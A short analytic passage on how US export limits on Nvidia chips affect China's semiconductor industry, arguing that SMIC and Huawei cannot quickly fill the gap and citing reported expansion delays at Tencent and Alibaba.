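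For now, extra demand helps the Chinese industry less than either side tends to assume. SMIC's advanced production is already too small for its customers, and Huawei can't fill its orders at home. If Washington blocks another 100,000 Nvidia chips, Chinese makers can't quickly replace them. They can charge higher prices and put the money into new factories, but these take years to build and need machines that are scarce. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) describes this happening after the November 2026 rule, when Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans while China pushed harder for chips of its own.
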